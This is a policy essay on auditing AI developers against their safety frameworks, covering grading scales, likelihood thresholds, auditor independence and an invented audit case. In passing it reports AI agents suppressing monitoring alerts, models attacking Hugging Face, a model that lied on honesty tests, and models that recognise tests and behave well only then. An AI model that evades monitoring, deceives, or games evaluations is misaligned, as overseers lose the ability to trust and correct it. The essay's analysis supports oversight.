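The most serious objection is that auditors could leak what they see or have it stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Their most vivid example, the theft of data from the bank Capital One, is weaker. They attribute it to an insider at the bank's cloud provider who found the flaw during a compliance review, but US prosecutors described a former employee who had scanned the provider's customers for badly configured accounts.

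They reply that companies can vet reviewers, log which files they open, divide sensitive material among them and keep the most sensitive documents in a guarded room. Banks and cloud companies already let outsiders check their security, and these reviews also find weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues add that software can let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Until it works at full scale, giving auditors deeper access will expose more of a company's sensitive information to them.

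The Illinois audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For the smallest of them, an AAL-1 audit at $600,000 would cost about 0.12% of revenue. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, who called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for such audits, both supported the bill.

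There may also be too few people able to do the work. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that boutique firms and the large international accounting firms could perform the audits. In the EU, however, the accounting firms declined to give any assurance on how platforms' algorithms work, and an AI company's algorithms are harder to understand. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* argues that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare and that the law will create demand for their skills. Many people with the right skills own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar these shareholders from leading an audit but let them help if they disclose their holdings, which seems a sensible compromise while the field is small.

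TechNet, a technology industry group, told Illinois legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The NYU centre replies that the audit is modest, because it checks a company against its own framework and does not judge whether the safeguards are adequate. This only partly answers the objection, because a company's own rules can still leave an auditor with many subjective decisions. OpenAI and its critics, for example, disagreed about what the same table in OpenAI's framework required. The centre accepts that the law will work only if developers publish concrete frameworks, but the Illinois Act, like California's, gives developers a reason to promise less.

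## Can a graded scale structure the audit of an AI lab?

Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but six companies may have to choose an audit format sooner. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline has been set for the auditors to finish. According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commission reviews of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

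A graded scale can structure the audit of an AI lab, but only if each finding includes more than the grade. A one-word grade cannot also convey how likely a breach is, how good the evidence is and how much the breach would matter.

### Five results on three scales

In a new invented case, an auditor examines a large Californian AI developer for the calendar year 2026 and ends up with five results:

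- Late report: the safety team recorded a critical safety incident on 1 June, so the company had to report it by 16 June. It filed the report on 25 June, nine days late.
- Early use: the company's framework requires danger tests "before deployment". Staff used a new model from 2 March, and the tests finished on 20 March. The company released the model to customers in April.
- Missing logs: the framework lets only approved staff reach the model weights. The access logs from 5 March to 13 April are gone, and nobody can explain why.
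- Unpublished report: the company promised on its website, outside its framework, to publish a report on misuse of its models by 30 September. It never did.
- Forecast: the company's own staff see a 70% chance that its next model will cross the framework's danger threshold for cyberattacks in early 2027. The framework requires stronger protections once a model crosses it.

Whether the early use complied with the framework depends on the meaning of "deploy". California's SB 53 defines the word as making a model available to a third party and mentions extensive internal use separately, which favours the company. But the framework does not adopt the statute's definition, and its security chapter uses the phrase "internal deployment".

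| Result | U.S. State Department scale | EU platform scale | Financial audit matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Violation | Negative | Unmodified if immaterial, otherwise qualified |
| Early use | Compliance concern | No conclusion, with an explanation | Unmodified or qualified, depending on the meaning the auditor adopts |
| Missing logs | Compliance concern | No conclusion, with an explanation | Qualified for "possible effects", or a disclaimer |
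| Unpublished report | Non-adherence | Outside the audit, unless the promise belongs to a code of conduct | Qualified at most, if the audit covers promises |
| Forecast | No finding | No conclusion, at most a recommendation | No effect on the opinion |
| Whole company | No overall grade | Negative, because of the late report | Perhaps a disclaimer, because of the missing logs |

The State Department's scale works best because it separates laws from promises and has a grade for doubt. But it gives the early use and the missing logs the same grade, although a lawyer could resolve the doubt about the early use and only a forensic search could resolve the doubt about the logs.

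An EU platform auditor could avoid the dispute over "deployment" by accepting the company's definition as a benchmark and concluding "positive with comments". The late report would still make the overall opinion negative, even though it is probably the least harmful breach.

The accountants' matrix covers only cases where the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, so it has no place for a dispute about what a rule means. The closest provision is a rule for "extremely rare circumstances" in IAASA's Irish edition of ISA 705. It requires an auditor with enough evidence on each of several uncertainties to disclaim an opinion anyway if their possible interaction makes it impossible to form one. The doubts in the invented audit do interact, because an untested model was running inside the company when the logs stopped, and nobody can tell whether the model itself reached the weights during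 the gap of about two weeks.

| Scale | What it conveys | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Whether a law or a promise is at stake, and whether the auditor has made up its mind | Likelihood, severity, the kind of doubt, and anything about the future |
| EU platforms | Whether the company met each requirement, at one fixed level of assurance | Suspected breaches, severity, and promises outside a code |
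| Financial audit | How much of the whole a problem could affect, and whether it is proven or possible | Likelihood, the source of the duty, and doubt about the rule |

Accountants do report one kind of forecast. If they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business over the next year, they say so in a separate section of their report. An AI auditor could also put the forecast about cyberattacks in a separate section, because the company's duty begins only when a model crosses the threshold.

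Under some rules the forecast would have to be a finding, since an expected speed-up is enough to meet the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy compares the expected progress with the fastest the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, the company would have to expect an 81-fold gain to meet the threshold. An auditor could check the company's forecast against that figure.

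### One verdict for twenty requirements

Suppose that a company faces 20 requirements and has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one. The chance that it meets them all is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

An auditor who must give one verdict and fail the company for any breach will therefore fail this fairly careful company in almost two years out of three. A careless company with only an 80% chance of meeting each requirement will fail about 99% of the time.

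A pass/fail verdict barely separates careful companies from careless ones. If half of all companies are careful and half are careless, learning that a company failed should raise a reader's probability that it is careless from 50% to only 61%. Learning that it broke four of the 20 requirements should raise that probability to 94%.

Real breaches tend to cluster, because a company with a weak security team will probably miss several security requirements. Clustering raises the chance of a clean year above 36%, and it can make a failing verdict a somewhat better sign of carelessness. The verdict still doesn't show how many requirements the company broke, and even a count of breaches would leave out their severity, so an auditor should list the findings in order of severity and avoid an overall grade. If the law requires an overall statement, as Illinois law will, the auditor can include the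 worst finding in the same sentence.

### A finding with separate fields

Most of the information that the three scales lose would survive if each finding had seven fields:

| Field | What the auditor enters |
|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The statute, framework clause or promise, and whether it was legally binding at the time |
| Judgement | Violation, non-adherence, compliance concern, adherence concern, no breach found, or no conclusion |
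| Likelihood | The auditor's best estimate and a plausible range |
| Strength of evidence | Weak, moderate or strong, with the reason |
| Access | What the auditor could see, and what it asked for but did not get |
| Severity | How much the breach matters if it occurred |
| What would settle the doubt | The record, test or ruling needed, and who could supply it |

The judgement field keeps the State Department's terms. The term "non-adherence" can sound like a lapse in paperwork, but that matters less when a separate field records severity. The likelihood is a number because readers understand numbers in the text better than words defined in a separate key.

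For the missing logs, the auditor has to work out the likelihood from indirect evidence. Before learning about the gap, the auditor thought that one company in ten would have let somebody without approval reach the weights in a period like this. That gives odds of 1 to 9. The auditor then estimates that a company with such a breach would lose its logs for those weeks 30% of the time, since somebody might want to delete them, and that a company without one would lose them 5% of the time. The gap is therefore six times likelier if there was a breach:

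$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{30\%}{5\%} = \frac{6}{9}, \qquad \frac{6}{6+9} = 40\%$$

The factor of six is a guess. If it were three, the probability would be 25%, and if it were twelve, it would be 57%. The finding should give that range:

| Field | Finding on the missing logs |
|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The framework's rule that only approved staff may reach the model weights. SB 53 made the framework legally binding throughout 2026. |
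| Judgement | Compliance concern. The doubt is factual. |
| Likelihood | About 40% that somebody without approval reached the weights between 5 March and 13 April, and plausibly anywhere from 25% to 57%. |
| Strength of evidence | Weak. The gap in the logs is the only sign of a breach. |
| Access | The auditor read the logs for the other 325 days of the year and interviewed four security staff. It asked for the cloud provider's transfer records and did not get them. |
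| Severity | High. A company cannot recall stolen weights. An untested model was also in use during part of the gap. |
| What would settle the doubt | The cloud provider's transfer records, which it deletes after 12 months. The company has to request them before 5 March 2027. |

For the early use, the auditor is almost certain of the facts and unsure of the rule:

| Field | Finding on the early use |
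|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The framework's promise to run danger tests "before deployment", legally binding under SB 53. |
| Judgement | Compliance concern. The doubt is legal. |
| Likelihood | About 55% that the promise covers use inside the company, and plausibly anywhere from 40% to 70%. |
| Strength of evidence | Strong on the facts, which rest on original usage records and dated test results. Weak on the meaning, which rests on one undefined word and no ruling. |
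| Access | The auditor saw all usage and test records. The company withheld early drafts of the framework, citing legal privilege. |
| Severity | Moderate. About 400 staff used the model for 18 days before the tests finished. The tests then found no dangerous ability. |
| What would settle the doubt | A court ruling, or the drafts if they show what the company meant. A new definition would settle only future cases. |

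The grades alone would show a regulator two compliance concerns, but the fields also show that the less likely breach is more urgent, because its evidence has an expiry date.

It may be hard to find anyone to settle the question of the early use, because, as Gallagher points out, no independent body resolves such disputes before a model ships. The auditor can still recommend a definition, whichever reading is right. According to Nolan, the Midas Project argued in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

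The late report needs much less explanation. It is about 98% likely to be a violation, the evidence is strong, and the severity is low. The unpublished report is a non-adherence, and the evidence for that is equally strong.

Auditors still have to judge how serious a breach is when the facts are clear. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, quotes Anthropic admitting that it completed some evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The lateness is easier to prove, but the weak tests could matter more because they can miss a dangerous ability.

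### How likely must a "violation" be?

Suppose that wrongly accusing a company does four times as much harm as missing a breach. If the probability of a breach is $p$, the expected harm of an accusation is $4(1-p)$ and the expected harm of staying silent is $p$. The auditor should accuse the company only if

$$4(1-p) < p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 80\%$$

The missing logs put the probability of a breach at 40%, far too low for the auditor to write "violation". A second piece of evidence, independent of the first and also six times as likely if there was a breach as if there wasn't, would raise the odds from 6:9 to 36:9, or exactly 80%. The auditor would still need a slightly higher probability.

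It is better to use one probability threshold for the word "violation" in every finding and leave the regulator to weigh severity when deciding what to do. Missing a theft of model weights is worse than missing a late form, but if auditors lowered the threshold for grave breaches, "violation" would mean 80% likely in one finding and 50% in the next, and readers couldn't tell which. American officials made a similar mistake in the 1970s when they put their caution into the estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields.

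A middle grade changes the sums. Suppose that publishing a concern does a fifth as much harm as missing a breach, whether or not there was one. The expected harms are then:

| Probability of a breach | Say nothing | Report a concern | Report a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

A concern is the best choice when the auditor is between 20% and 95% sure that the company violated a requirement. An auditor who is 90% sure would accuse the company if the scale had only two grades, but has good reason to write "concern" when that grade is available.

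### Would auditors hide behind the middle grade?

Critics of the State Department have long suspected something like this. The *Annual Compliance Report* from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accuses the department of being "too quick to tolerate" breaches of arms control agreements. It also expresses surprise that the department did not mention the low-yield nuclear tests by China and Russia that a bipartisan commission had referred to in 2009.

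Removing the middle grade doesn't make auditors more willing to reach a conclusion, though. The EU's platform auditors had no middle grade, and in their first year they declined to reach a conclusion in about one case in twelve. It would be better to bind auditors to a published rule that they must use the word "violation" for any likelihood above 80%, even where the calculations above would favour a "concern". This would somewhat increase the risk of false accusations, but that seems acceptable for a word with a fixed meaning.

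A timid auditor could still lower an 85% estimate to 79%. Gallagher reports that xAI, whose framework barred models that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test, later released one that lied 49% of the time. One result just under a limit proves nothing. But if an auditor's estimates kept landing between 75% and 80%, a regulator would notice, much as the researchers in Gujarat noticed the pollution readings that bunched below the legal limit. Nobody could see such a pattern if the audits only listed "concerns".

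### Bargaining and lawsuits

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency withheld the top rating, the bank went to a more accommodating competitor. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers, too, can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

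A graded scale gives a company more room to bargain over findings. A company that could never get a "violation" changed to "no breach found" might get it changed to a "concern". Under IAASA's standard, an auditor who expects to modify an opinion must tell the company's board the reasons and the proposed wording. This is sensible because the board may spot a factual error, but it also gives the company an opportunity to bargain over the wording.

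The European Commission requires platforms and their auditors to agree in advance on how they will resolve disputes, and to annex the agreement to the audit report. Readers can see the procedure but may not learn which findings the parties disputed. An auditor of an AI lab could also publish every field that changed after the company saw the draft and explain each change, such as a drop in likelihood from 85% to 60% when the evidence stayed the same.

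No reporting format can stop a company from hiring a more pliable auditor the next year. To prevent that, someone other than the company would have to choose the auditor.

Liability can push both sides towards saying less. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards, so what a company knew can matter in court. A company that receives a written 40% concern about its model weights can no longer claim it wasn't told.

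Scholl worries about the opposite problem, that audits will protect companies too well. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has proposed giving developers partial protection from liability if licensed private verifiers certify them. The verifiers may have little to fear, since the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

A finding with separate fields for likelihood and severity would do little to shield a company, because nobody could mistake "40% likely, high severity" for a certificate. Legal protection for auditors who record doubt honestly would also help. SB 53 already exempts developers' statements from its ban on misleading claims if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators could give auditors similar protection for estimates that were reasonable on the evidence they recorded. The developers'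 exemption would then be hard to claim for a company that ignored the audit, because managers who had read the finding on the missing logs could hardly call it reasonable to announce that the weights had never been at risk.

### Suspicion without proof

At a 40% probability of violation, six out of ten companies in the same position would have kept the rule. A published concern could still drive away their customers or hurt their share price, and they would have no trial in which to clear themselves. The FAS article made a similar complaint on behalf of states when it accused the State Department of "offering little evidence." The department's decade-old concern about Burma shows how long a suspicion can last.

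The objection is right that a concern needs limits. The auditor could print the company's reply beside the finding, and could let each concern lapse after a year unless new evidence appears or the company has held back the evidence that would settle the matter. In the invented audit, the company can probably end the suspicion by asking its cloud provider for some files. The State Department doesn't give Burma as easy a way to resolve its concern.

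Another option is to tell the regulator first and the public later. SB 53 sets a precedent by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. A 60-day delay would give the company time to get the records. But keeping a concern confidential permanently would expose customers to a risk they didn't know about, so the delay should have a fixed end.

### Too few cases to learn from

Nobody yet knows whether AI auditors would be well calibrated, and the arms control record is of little help. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviews 35 years of American assessments, but Ford was a senior official in the department that writes them.

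Checking whether an auditor's stated probabilities are accurate takes many settled cases. If an auditor's "80%" findings prove true 60% of the time, it takes about 16 settled cases before the gap reaches two standard errors, the usual rough test for whether a result is more than luck. If they prove true 70% of the time, it takes about 64. If six companies each have 20 requirements audited every year, a tenth of the 120 findings are hedged at around 80%, and half of those are eventually settled, there are six usable cases a year. Detecting the larger error would then take nearly three years, and detecting the smaller one more than ten.

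From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly information on critical safety incidents, but SB 53 requires it to be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders will not be able to match an incident to an auditor's finding about a particular company. The statistics may also leave out important events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. It is doubtful that the attack met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm such as death or injury. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked for the law to require monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

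Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents and must strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. The state could do both by privately scoring auditors, using the incident reports it already receives. Regulators could also give auditors invented case files with known answers, which would provide dozens of scored estimates in a few weeks. Performance on invented cases may not carry over to real companies, but it would expose an auditor whose findings are correct only 55% of the time when they are rated 80% likely.

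Scarce data are a reason to give wide ranges. They are no reason to prefer words, which can't be scored at all.

### Models that notice the test or change after it

Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Even without deception, a test may reveal little about behaviour elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, called the problem of testing several interacting AI systems "a mess".

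This objection is weaker against compliance audits than against judgements about safety. All the breaches alleged in the invented audit concern what the company did, such as when it filed a report or finished its tests, and a model's behaviour under test doesn't change those dates.

It matters a great deal when the company has promised something about the model itself, for instance that it will not sabotage the company's software. Suppose that an auditor starts with a 30% probability that a model breaks such a promise, and that a test would catch 95% of models that do. A clean result then lowers the probability to 2%. But if such a model recognises the test 60% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches only 38% of them ($0.95 \times 0.4$). The same clean result lowers the probability only to 21%:

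$$\frac{0.3 \times (1-0.38)}{1 - 0.3 \times 0.38} \approx 21\%$$

The auditor should record in the access field whether the model could have recognised the test and how, if at all, anyone checked. If nobody checked, a likelihood of 2% is unjustified.

A finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors should state which version each finding about a model's behaviour covers, and the finding should lapse when the company substantially modifies that version. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a company releases a substantially modified model, which gives the auditor a date on which the finding can lapse.

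However, the company initially decides whether a modification is substantial, and it may have reason to say that it isn't. When Google updated its Deep Think mode in February 2026, it said that the evaluations of the older model still applied. An auditor would need the company's internal record of which version was running on which day to avoid relying on the company's word in a dispute over whether a finding has lapsed.
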